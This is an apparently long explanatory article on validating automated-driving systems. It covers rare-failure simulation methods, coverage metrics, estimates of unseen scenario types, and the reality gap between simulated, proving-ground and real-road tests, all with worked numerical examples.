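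One method starts with simulated drivers who behave like those in recorded traffic, but occasionally makes a driver overlook a neighbouring car. It adjusts how often this happens until the mix of simulated crash types matches crash statistics. At each moment, the simulation multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby car could make by the probability that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, and adds up the results for each car. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car with the highest total, while all the others behave naturally.

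The weight of a run is the product, over every step, of the real probability of what happened divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a neighbouring car would cut in with a probability of one in 1,000, and the test raises this to one in two. A cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.002, and no cut-in multiplies it by almost 2. After ten such moments without a cut-in, the weight is about 1,000, so a crash from some other cause would dominate the estimate. This is a good reason to alter few manoeuvres and keep changes moderate.

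Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the automated car to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous. If the car fails in situations that a human would handle, as in the long-range example, nothing makes the environment produce those situations more often.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. The estimate is clear evidence that the system isn't ready, but Autoware.Universe was an easy case for the method because crashes were so frequent. At one crash per 330 miles, ordinary simulation would reach a 10% error after about 33,000 miles.

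The same framework includes a pass-or-fail test with selected scenarios for each driving skill, such as handling a cut-in. Engineers grade the cut-ins by how hard the car must brake, leave out those that are trivial or where a crash is unavoidable, and test the harder ones more densely. Autoware.Universe passed the test for 6 of 14 skills. A pass comes with a confidence level, not a crash rate, and that level relies on the assumption that a car that handles one cut-in will probably handle similar ones.

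### Approaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation estimates a rare failure as a series of more common events. If d is the closest distance between the cars and d₁ to d₅ are smaller and smaller limits, then:

P(collision) = P(d < d₁) × P(d < d₂ | d < d₁) × … × P(collision | d < d₅)

The engineers simulate 1,000 ordinary cut-ins and keep the 100 in which the cars come closest. They call the largest distance among these d₁. They then make small random changes to the gap and speed of these 100, accept the changes in a way that preserves the natural frequencies, and reject any cut-in in which the cars don't come closer than d₁. Once they have 1,000 cut-ins with distances below d₁, they again keep the closest 100. After six steps, each keeping one in ten, they reach cut-ins as rare as one in a million with about 5,500 runs.

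The relative error is then at least 23%, and higher in practice because cut-ins produced by small changes resemble each other. Reducing it to 10% takes at least 30,000 runs.

This method would probably miss the long-range fault too. The first 1,000 cut-ins are unlikely to include one that triggers the fault, and small changes to tight cut-ins don't produce one. As with an undetected pedestrian, no near miss occurs beforehand to warn of the fault.

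Song and colleagues presented a version of this method by Ji and colleagues to practitioners at their partner car manufacturer. The practitioners already used similar techniques and saw scenarios with many parameters as the main limitation.

### Ten runs instead of thousands

On a proving ground, even a few hundred cut-ins may be too many. Li and colleagues therefore propose few-shot testing, which uses a fixed set of 5, 10 or 20 scenarios. They simulate several surrogate vehicles across the whole range of gaps and speeds, then train a network to judge how similar the scenarios are. Each selected scenario gets a weight according to how much of ordinary traffic it represents, and the weights add up to one:

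failure rate = Σ weight × result

An optimiser chooses the scenarios that minimise the largest error across the surrogates. Most of these scenarios lie near the boundary between passing and failing, where the surrogates differ most.

The method was tested in simulation on three vehicles that crashed in 0.07% to 0.3% of cut-ins. With ten scenarios, its average error was between 20% and 31% of the true crash rate, compared with 97% to 116% for scenarios spread evenly over the range. Ten random cut-ins from ordinary traffic would usually include no crash, so the estimated crash rate would be zero.

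The surrogates and the tested vehicles all used the same simple driving model with different settings, so their boundaries had similar shapes. If the tested vehicle's results are a weighted mixture of the surrogates' results, the method guarantees an error of at most 0.015 percentage points with ten scenarios, which is about 150 times a failure rate of one in a million. An unexpected defect, such as the long-range fault, also breaks the mixture assumption. Few-shot testing may be useful for comparing similar vehicles, but it can't show that failures are rare.

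### Making a commercial truck fail

In the truck trial, Warner and colleagues looked only for failures. They simulated a car cutting in front of a truck that used commercial driving software, and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors. The failure-free formula gives 95% confidence that it would collide in at most about one run in 670. A simple academic driving model collided in 40% of runs. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, supported the work and employs three of the co-authors.

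They then tried two methods that learn which errors cause collisions. One of them, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most probable sequence of errors that leads to a collision. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. At each time step the program adds an error to the car's position and gets a higher reward for more probable errors. If the run ends without a collision, the program gets a penalty that grows with the closest distance.

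Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model also used to create images, to produce whole sequences of errors. The researchers simulate these sequences, keep the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrain the model on them, and repeat. The method is meant to find a greater variety of failures.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
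|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 2,000 | 0% | No collision |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The run counts exclude training, but both methods used fewer runs than the random test even with training included. Adaptive stress testing needed far fewer runs to find each collision, but the collisions followed similar patterns and relied on much less probable errors. The diffusion model found only nine collisions, and their error sequences were about as probable as those in the random test. Avoiding four of them would have required more braking than the truck could deliver. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

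Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is a failure rate, because both programs had learned to cause collisions. To calculate a rate, the engineers would need the probability of each error sequence both in operation and under the trained program. For operation, the trial assumed normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres. This represents the worst sensor the specification would allow, not a measured one. The method also scores each time step separately, which makes the persistent errors of a badly aligned sensor look extremely improbable.

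The failures are still useful for repairs. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a dataset, to reduce 300 error sequences from adaptive stress testing to three typical ones. These three sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, so engineers could replay them after a software change to check whether it helped.

### Too many parameters

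Practitioners at the manufacturer that worked with Song and colleagues doubted many of these methods. They noted that even simple driving situations need many parameters, and that it is often unclear which ones the studies include and how the methods handle so many. A realistic cut-in also depends on how fast the other car changes lanes, whether it brakes, the road surface, the light and the surrounding traffic. With 11 values for each parameter, a full grid requires 121 runs for two parameters, 1.8 million for six and 26 billion for ten.

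Random sampling needs 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure, whether the scenario has two parameters or 200. Methods that save runs have to learn which scenarios are dangerous, and each additional parameter makes this harder. A Gaussian process needs tested scenarios near the untested ones, but with ten parameters almost every scenario is far from all the others.

Importance sampling needs more runs if engineers also change the frequencies of parameters that have nothing to do with the failure, such as the other car's colour. If the average squared weight for each of these parameters is 1.5, ten of them multiply the number of runs needed by 58, and 50 multiply it by more than 600 million. Engineers therefore have to know which parameters matter before importance sampling can save any effort.

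The practitioners also doubted that all generated scenarios were realistic. Many of the company's own scenarios are replays of recorded drives, which engineers can't freely change, and methods with several stages are hard to add to existing tools. The practitioners asked for a common framework to compare the methods. It would need to include random search as a baseline and count training runs, since Awasthi and colleagues' results look much weaker against random search, and SimFusion loses its advantage in the pedestrian scenario if a developer trains it for only one search.

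## Measuring coverage and what has not been seen

When a search for failures finds none, engineers need to know how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their tests have reached. Coverage measures this as the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. Nobody can list every situation in traffic, so engineers must choose the set, and the measured coverage depends on their choice.

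### One test programme, five coverage figures

*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that the most common measure was requirements coverage, the share of written requirements that engineers have tested. Eight publications used scenario coverage, which counts predefined scenarios such as lane changes, and six used situation coverage, which counts the situations a vehicle may face. Requirements coverage can miss gaps in the testing of learned models. If the requirements don't mention dark clothing, tests can cover all of them without including anyone wearing it.

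Suppose an ODD has three attributes: lighting (day, dusk or night), weather (dry or rain) and road (city or country). Engineers test nine of the 12 combinations, leaving out rain at dusk in the city and rain at night on both kinds of road. Their rain tests all take place in light rain, and only the city streets are lit at night.

| What the list contains | Items | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
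| Single values, such as "dusk" | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Pairs, such as "dusk and rain" | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| Full combinations | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| The same, with light and heavy rain separate | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| The same, with lit and unlit nights separate | 24 | 9 | 38% |

Coverage falls from 100% to 38% although the engineers haven't added or removed a test.

Pairwise coverage is popular because it needs few tests. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and about 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair. But the triggering condition at the dusk crossing combined dusk, a dark coat and a parked van. Ten attributes have 3,240 such combinations of three values, and 15 tests can include at most 1,800 of them.

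For continuous parameters, engineers have to choose the size of the cells. The earlier cut-in scenario had gaps from 0 to 90 metres and a 30 m/s range of relative speeds. Cells of 10 metres by 5 m/s give a grid of 54, so one test in each cell gives 100% coverage. If they halve the cell width for both parameters, the same 54 tests cover 25% of the new grid. With six parameters, halving the cell width for each would reduce coverage from 100% to 1.6%.

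Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues write in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French research project PRISSMA, that a coarse grid can miss critical cases between its points, while a fine one takes too much computing. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that validation requires about ten times as many scenarios as developers can feasibly simulate.

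### Taking the size of the cells into account

Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, propose reporting coverage together with a measure of how coarse the tests are. They divide the distribution of each parameter in recorded traffic into sections, each represented by one test value. A section's contribution to coverage is the probability that the parameter falls within it. They also calculate the variance within each section, which shows how far real values typically lie from the test value.

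Suppose all gaps from 0 to 90 metres are equally common. If the whole range is treated as one section, a single test at 45 metres gives 100% coverage, but the standard deviation within that section is 26 metres. Testing nine sections of 10 metres also gives 100% coverage, with a standard deviation of 2.9 metres within each. The coverage figure alone therefore doesn't show which of these programmes a manufacturer ran.

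The method places test values using k-means clustering, which groups similar values and minimises the variance within the groups. Sections are therefore narrower where values are more common. For two scenarios at one recorded intersection, using the traffic data reduced the number of test cases by 83% and 76%, compared with a programme that treats all parameter values as equally likely and reaches the same average variance. These figures measure how efficiently the tests represent ordinary traffic, not whether they find as many failures.

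Weissensteiner and Stettinger also suggest a rule for combining the two measures:

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250 r + 10)

They call r the residual risk and set it to 1/j, where j is the number of equal sections that would give the same variance if all values were equally likely. For r = 0.02, or 50 sections, the rule requires 93.3% coverage. They present the formula as a simplified illustration. Because r measures only how coarse the tests are, a value of 0.02 doesn't mean a 2% chance of harm.

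Probability-weighted coverage can be high even when the cases that cause rare failures have not been tested. One threshold they suggest is 99.73%, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean, which leaves out 2,700 in every million cut-ins. In the earlier example, all failures came from tight cut-ins (100 per million) and long-range ones (10 per million), so a programme could meet the threshold without testing either. Engineers who use this measure therefore need a separate search for failures in the tails.

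### Coverage of recorded driving

Engineers often derive test scenarios from recordings, which may have gaps. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD from whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings.

For the first question, they label each scenario with a category, such as "cut-in", and with tags taken from the ODD. If N is the number of scenarios with a given tag in a given category, and engineers want at least n of each, then:

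coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

As an invented example, take two categories and three tags:

| Category | Rain | Dusk | Lorry nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 40 | 12 | 3 |
| Car ahead brakes | 25 | 10 | 0 |

For n = 1, five of the six cells count, which gives 83%. For n = 10, the sum is 10 + 10 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 0 = 43 out of 60, or 72%. The 40 cut-ins in rain count as only ten, so collecting more of them can't make up for the missing lorries.

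The researchers applied this to HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. For n = 10, coverage was 100%. But the tags described only attributes of the surrounding vehicles, such as type, position and speed, so this result doesn't measure coverage of rain or darkness.

For the second question, they measured how much of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario and found that about 75% did. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list, and often there was no other vehicle at all. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. The gap was harmless here, but the check helps engineers find moments that their categories don't describe.

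### Estimating what has not been seen

A list can be fully covered and still lack types of situation that occur on the road. Engineers can't name these types, but they can estimate how often the vehicle will meet one. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing:

share of future encounters that are of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all observations

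If test vehicles record 10,000 encounters and 100 types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 100/10,000, or 1%. If one encounter were removed at random, its type would be missing from the rest only if it had been seen once, which is true of 100 of the 10,000 encounters. The next encounter on the road has almost the same chance of being a type not found among the others.

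If another 50 types appeared exactly twice, the approximate 95% interval is 0.7% to 1.3%. At a rate of 1%, a car with one encounter per kilometre would meet a new type about every 100 km. The estimate doesn't show how many unseen types exist or whether any of them is dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the recorded encounters are a representative, independent sample of future driving. If all 10,000 come from motorways in summer, the 1% estimate applies only to those conditions. Counting video frames instead of encounters can also wrongly reduce the estimate to almost zero, because a kangaroo that crosses the road once may appear in 50 frames, and its type then no longer counts as seen once.

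The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types. If every encounter is its own type, all 10,000 are single sightings and the estimate is 100%. If "animal on the road" is one type, a deer seen earlier makes the kangaroo count as known, although a detector may recognise one and not the other.

### When to stop collecting

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many random football stickers it takes to fill an album. They count how often each known scenario type occurs, add one hypothetical unseen type with an assumed probability, and simulate how many encounters it takes to see every type at least once. If the recordings contain more encounters than that and no new type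 has appeared, they consider the list complete for types at least as common as the hypothetical one.

The table shows their results for an invented distribution of 15 motorway types:

| Probability of the unseen type | Encounters for 95% confidence | Encounters for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,000 | 511,000 |

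The first two rows match the failure-free formula from the road tests, which gives 3.0/p and 4.6/p encounters for a type with probability p. For the third row, the formula gives 300,000 and 461,000, so the simulated figures look about 11% too high.

Engineers can make a stronger claim if they finalize the list of types before collecting new encounters. If 30,000 independent new encounters all fit the list, they can say with 95% confidence that all the missing types together make up at most one in 10,000 encounters. This works only if the people sorting the recordings can record that an encounter fits no type. Hauer and colleagues based one of their distributions on real data that earlier researchers had sorted into six hand-defined types. They note that this procedure prevents anyone from discovering additional types.

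Narrower types make each test more representative of its type, but seeing every type takes longer. If engineers divide every type into ten equally common ones, they need about ten times as many encounters to see them all.

Even with a complete list of types, engineers may not know how parameters such as the gap vary within each one. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) examines when developers have collected enough field data. One measure is the expected squared error of the estimated parameter distribution. This error shrinks as data accumulate but never reaches zero, so the measure can't reach 100%, which the 2024 paper on coverage metrics counts as a disadvantage. With a standard kernel estimate, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data for one parameter and four times as much for four. The error also depends mainly on common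 values, so a small error is weak evidence that engineers know how often tight cut-ins occur.

### Same label, different pixels

All these lists describe situations in words or numbers that people understand, while a camera network receives pixels. A coverage tool counts two crossings labelled "pedestrian, dusk, dry, city" in the same cell, even if one pedestrian stands out against a white wall and the other wears a dark coat in front of a hedge. If 20% of crossings in that cell have a dark background, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians against dark backgrounds and none elsewhere, its miss rate for the cell is 1%. Thirty tests in front of the white wall would count as thorough coverage of the cell without revealing any of these misses.

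Smaller cells don't necessarily solve this, because engineers may divide the cell by speed or distance when the background is what matters. According to Weissensteiner and Stettinger, Mori and colleagues showed in 2022 that certain ways of dividing scenarios into discrete cases can't support a sufficient safety argument for perception networks.

Paardekooper and Borth (2024), in *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, call this the semantic gap and propose to bridge it with three models. The first describes the ODD in probabilities. The second is a failure mode and effects analysis of the learned component, which lists how it can fail and what each failure leads to. The third, the fitness-for-purpose model, combines the first two to assess whether the system does what its environment requires. *Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated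 driving systems*, a summary by the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that this third model tracks the quality of the information that passes between components.

Suppose a detector first reports pedestrians in front of dark backgrounds at 20 metres. Based on the earlier braking distances for a dry road, a car at 30 km/h needs the detection by 14 metres, so 20 metres is early enough. At 50 km/h the car needs it by 27 metres, so 20 metres is too late. The ODD model would show how often cars meet such backgrounds at each speed, and engineers could then concentrate their tests on the faster streets.

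Paardekooper and Borth describe their work as only an outline of a methodology. Its success would depend on whether engineers include the right image properties. If nobody thinks to include the background, the two crossings will be identical in the model, just as they were in the list of labels.

### Coverage inside the network

Testers can also measure coverage in the network itself. In ordinary software, they commonly measure branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests have executed. The equivalent for networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output is above zero for at least one test image. If one image activates 300 of 1,000 neurons and a second activates 350, including 200 of the same ones, neuron coverage is 45%.

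Régnier and colleagues give several reasons why the analogy fails. Conventional programs have separate branches for handling errors, so a tester can see whether the tests have reached them. A network has no such branches, and a correct and an incorrect detection may activate largely the same neurons. Tools that create images to raise neuron coverage also tend to produce many invalid ones that people have to sort out. The measure also doesn't indicate whether the network's answer is right. The PRISSMA report concludes that coverage metrics are of limited use. This agrees with Weiss and Tonella's comparison, in which neuron coverage ranked images worse than chance.

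Neuron coverage is easier to justify as a guide for generating new tests. DeepTest alters road images to activate more neurons and checks whether the steering command stays similar, since adding rain to an image shouldn't change the direction of the road. This check, known as metamorphic testing, doesn't require a known correct steering command for each image. Other researchers have added a generative model to keep the images realistic. A change in steering indicates a likely fault, but the evidence comes from comparing the two steering commands rather than from neuron coverage. A network could reach 100% neuron coverage without ever receiving an image of a dark coat.

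### Labelling coverage automatically

People can't label every clip from a large fleet by hand. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project by Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, automates the labelling. People first label a small set of clips, each about ten seconds long, using about 95 types of traffic conflict from a large US driving study. The researchers train a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, on these clips and use it to label many more. They then train a small model, also called SCOUT, to predict the same labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed.

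This avoids running the large model on every clip, and the researchers report that SCOUT maintains high accuracy with much less computation. They acknowledge that its accuracy depends on the quality of the large model's labels. Errors matter most for rare conflicts. If a conflict occurs in one of 10,000 clips and the model wrongly reports it in 1% of the others, the database will show about 100 examples, of which at most one is real. The rarest categories can therefore appear well covered. Having people check every clip labeled with a rare category would correct this with little effort.

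A second weakness, which is harder to remove, is that both the pipeline and SCOUT may miss a pedestrian the car never detects. The pipeline selects clips partly by sensor data such as distance to collision and braking, and SCOUT's inputs come from the car's perception software. Engineers should therefore also label some clips chosen at random from the raw video.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated miles

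Some companies cite the distance they have driven in simulation as evidence of safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 肖 (2026) asked Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, about a claim of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles. Sifakis replied that such figures are meaningless unless the company links them to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he says, engineers have an established theory of coverage for conventional software but none for automated vehicles, and without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Sifakis advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is building its own robotaxi fleet.

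Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that coverage saves effort only if one test can stand for others. If a car brakes safely from 30 m/s, for example, engineers would like to conclude that it also brakes safely from every lower speed it passed through. They call a system with this property determinate. They tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation. None was determinate when accelerating, and seven were not determinate when braking either. One of those seven, Apollo, needed 26 metres more to stop when a test started at 27.5 m/s than it needed from that speed during a test that started at 30 m/s.

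Five of the eight systems also failed easier tests after passing harder ones, or were needlessly cautious in the easier tests. In earlier work, the group found systems that passed a test but failed it when the whole arrangement of vehicles was rotated on the map. An ordinary list of scenarios would count the original and rotated versions as the same case. Commercial systems may behave more consistently than these open research systems, but a manufacturer would have to show this before letting one test represent a whole cell.

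Li and colleagues recommend designing systems to be consistent in both respects, which would make it possible to estimate coverage for certain basic conflicts between vehicles. They find it hard to imagine how developers could guarantee this for end-to-end learned systems.

Statistical testing with random sampling doesn't need one test to represent similar situations. If engineers sample situations as often as they occur in traffic, the failure-free formula gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, even if the system behaves erratically from one situation to the next. Ten billion miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the system crashes at most three times per 10 billion miles. At an average of 25 mph, that distance takes 400 million hours, just enough to demonstrate the 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Li and colleagues give as the required level.

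Sifakis therefore goes too far if he means that no safety claim can be scientific without a theory of coverage. But he is right to ask for the test conditions, because the statistical argument fails if the simulated miles aren't a representative sample. The ten built-in maps of the CARLA simulator contain only two roundabouts, so a billion miles on them would still test only those two. The miles must also come from one software version, and the simulator must reproduce the failures that would happen on the road. If every simulated pedestrian wears light clothing, even 10 billion miles provide no evidence about the woman in the dark coat.

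## When simulation results hold on real roads

A simulated test is evidence of how a vehicle performs on real roads only if the vehicle would behave in much the same way there. The difference between a simulated run and the matching real one is called the reality gap. A test can mix real and artificial parts, and each artificial part can add to the gap.

### Which parts of a test are real

The table compares common ways of testing the same driving software.

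| Test | Sensor data | Other road users | Vehicle's motion | Software's decisions change what happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | No |
| Closed-loop simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Neural reconstruction | Generated from a recording | Recorded or simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Hardware in the loop | Usually simulated | Simulated | Mostly simulated | Yes |
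| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Yes |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real and simulated | Real | Yes |
| Proving ground | Real | Dummies, robots or trained drivers | Real | Yes |

In closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move the simulated car, and the next image shows the scene from its new position. Hardware-in-the-loop tests include a real component, often the control unit that will run the software in the car, so engineers can check whether the software runs too slowly on it. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives in an empty area or on a test rig while its software receives simulated sensor data. Mixed reality adds virtual obstacles to the images from the car's camera, so nobody is hurt if the car fails to brake for a virtual pedestrian.

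These names are only a rough guide. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and noted which of six components were real in each: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensor data, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and its control computer. Forty-eight studies simulated all six. No other combination occurred in more than 12 studies, and 37 combinations occurred only once.

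### Why a recording can't show the effect of steering differently

In log replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to new software and compare its output with labels or with what the human driver did. This takes little effort and the images are real, so it works well for testing perception. If a new detector misses a pedestrian in the recording, the engineers have found a real error in the detector.

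But the recording contains only what the camera recorded from the path the car took. If the driver in the dusk recording braked and the new software would not have, the next images still show the car slowing down and the woman reaching the far kerb. The software therefore receives the same images whether or not it would have hit her.

Small errors can't build up in the replay either. If the software's steering leaves a car at 50 km/h pointing one degree to the left, the car drifts by 24 cm per second and is almost a metre out of place after four seconds. In the replay, every new image shows the car where it was during the recording, so the engineers see a series of small steering errors but never see the car leave its lane. Other drivers also don't react to the new software's decisions, even if it would have pulled out in front of them.

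*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far tests in which other road users follow fixed paths can differ from closed-loop tests, in which they react. It used nuPlan, a public dataset for testing planners. At intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of test was only about 0.43 on whether the time to collision fell below one second, so a straight-line prediction from the fixed-path results would explain about 18% of the variation in the closed-loop ones.

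### Rebuilding recorded scenes

Neural reconstruction lets the simulated car leave the recorded path. Engineers train a model on the recorded images until it can reproduce them, then use it to render the scene from places the camera never was. One type of model, the neural radiance field, is a network that gives the colour and density at every point in the scene. Another, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs.

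The model has data only on what the camera recorded. If the parked van hid part of the pavement throughout the recording, that part may come into view when the simulated car moves two metres to the left, and what the model shows there is a guess. A good match with the recorded images is therefore weak evidence that the new views are right. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend also checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Someone still has to model how the woman would react to a car that approached faster than the recorded one.

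Manufacturers face a similar problem when reusing recordings of old drives for a vehicle with new sensors. Betschinske and colleagues found no published proof that this works. Suppose the old camera has 20 pixels per degree and the new one has 40. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, standing 40 metres away, would be 49 pixels tall in the old recording and 97 in the new camera's image. Software can enlarge the old image, but it can't recover the faint edge between a dark coat and a hedge if the old camera didn't record it. Converting high-resolution images to a lower resolution is easier, although noise, exposure and colour may still differ.

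Engineers can check such a conversion by mounting both cameras on one car. They convert the old camera's images, run the detector on the converted images and on the new camera's images, and compare the results. Good agreement supports reusing the old camera's recordings from other drives in similar conditions, but a comparison made in summer provides no evidence that the conversion works in snow.

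### Proving grounds

Engineers can repeat a dangerous crossing on a proving ground with the real car, camera, tyres and brakes, using a dummy in place of a pedestrian. The dummy may move more stiffly than a person or reflect radar differently, and the track may have no hedge behind the dummy. Three of the 235 studies used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray, which makes the weather repeatable but not necessarily realistic.

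An eight-hour day allows 96 crossings at five minutes each. If the car stops every time, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3.1% of such crossings. Ninety-six crossings are far too few to show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, but they are enough for a useful check on a simulator. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues did such a check by specifying scenarios in simulation and then repeating matching ones with a real vehicle.

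### Where the gap comes from

Sensor models are a source of error. A simulated camera may have too little noise, or a simulated coat may reflect too much light. A lidar model may leave out spray, or return points from dark surfaces that a real lidar would miss. Making images look realistic isn't enough, because two images that look alike to a person can still produce different internal values in a network.

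Simulated road users can also behave unrealistically. If simulated drivers always make room when the automated car merges, the test never shows how the car responds when someone refuses. If they are more aggressive than real drivers, engineers may spend weeks on collisions that would hardly ever happen on real roads.

Errors in simulated vehicle dynamics affect how far the simulated car travels and how tightly it turns. If the simulator assumes dry asphalt and the real road is wet, the real car needs about 10 metres more than the simulated one to stop from 50 km/h, as calculated earlier.

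Differences in timing can matter just as much. The same calculation included 0.3 seconds for the software to pass a detection to the planner. If a simulator leaves out this delay, the simulated car can stop from 50 km/h within 21 metres on a dry road, while the real car needs 25. If the woman is first detected at 23 metres, the simulated car stops 2 metres in front of her, but the real car hits her at about 19 km/h. Only two studies in the review tried to reduce the gap by modelling the computer's delays.

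### False confidence and false alarms

When a simulator is easier than the road, the system can pass tests that it would fail in reality, and this false confidence can leave a dangerous fault in the released car. A simulator that is harder than the road, or simply wrong, can cause false alarms, which waste engineers' time on failures that would not happen in reality.

Suppose engineers run 200 crossings both in simulation and on a track:

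| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 18 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 162 |

The simulation and track results agree in 174 of 200 crossings, or 87%. This overall rate is a poor measure of the simulator, because one that always passed the car would agree with the track in 90% of these crossings. The car passes in simulation in 8 of the 20 crossings that it fails on the track, and 18 of the 30 simulated failures are false alarms.

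Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all four numbers and separating routine scenarios from those near the boundary between passing and failing. Engineers can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring more space between the car and the pedestrian. This usually produces more false alarms, so they should report both rates before and after the change.

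A single disagreement between a simulated run and a real one doesn't prove that the simulator is wrong, because two real runs of the same scenario can also end differently. Some simulators also give different results when engineers repeat an identical test. Engineers have to repeat both the simulated and the real runs to separate this random variation from the reality gap.

### What 235 studies measured

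In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of peer-reviewed publications from 2018 onwards and selected 235 studies from 4,195 results. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the reality gap and 56 only measured it. Nearly all (222) reported some measurement or validation, and 132 compared simulated and real results directly. But 15 of the studies that proposed a way to reduce the gap didn't properly evaluate whether it worked.

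Many of the comparisons stopped well before the test result:

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Nothing | 23 |

A difference in the camera image matters for a test if it changes the car's driving enough to change whether the car passes. Better images may leave the driving unchanged, and a short delay can turn a pass into a collision. Checking this requires measurements at several points, but only 61 studies used metrics from at least two of the first four rows, and three of those used metrics from all four.

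Even those 61 studies didn't necessarily trace a particular difference to a changed verdict, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many did. The number is probably small, since only 34 studies measured safety outcomes and eight reported pass-or-fail or disengagement rates. The review leaves out industrial reports, so manufacturers may have better evidence outside peer-reviewed journals.

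### Four ways to test the same small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, provide one of the more direct comparisons of verdicts. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the tests in simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality setups. A motion-capture system tracked the real car's position, and a digital copy of the car and tracks provided the simulated parts.

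The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a network that turned camera images into driving commands. The modular system used a depth sensor to find obstacles, then planned a path around them. The obstacles were on straight sections in the easy scenario, and on or just after a bend in the hard one. Both systems were also tested on a track in an unfamiliar room. A run failed if the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

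| Scenario and system | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, both systems | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

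The simulation overestimated failures in some cases and underestimated them in others. In the hard scenario, the end-to-end system did very poorly in simulation, but the real car completed every run. In the new room, the system did better in simulation than on the real car. The simulation also missed the modular system's four real failures in the hard scenario. Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real car in every comparison.

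The researchers then bypassed the modular system's depth sensor and gave it the true positions of the obstacles. The system now completed all eight runs of the hard scenario, both in simulation and in reality. The failures had therefore come from perception, which the simulated sensor made too easy.

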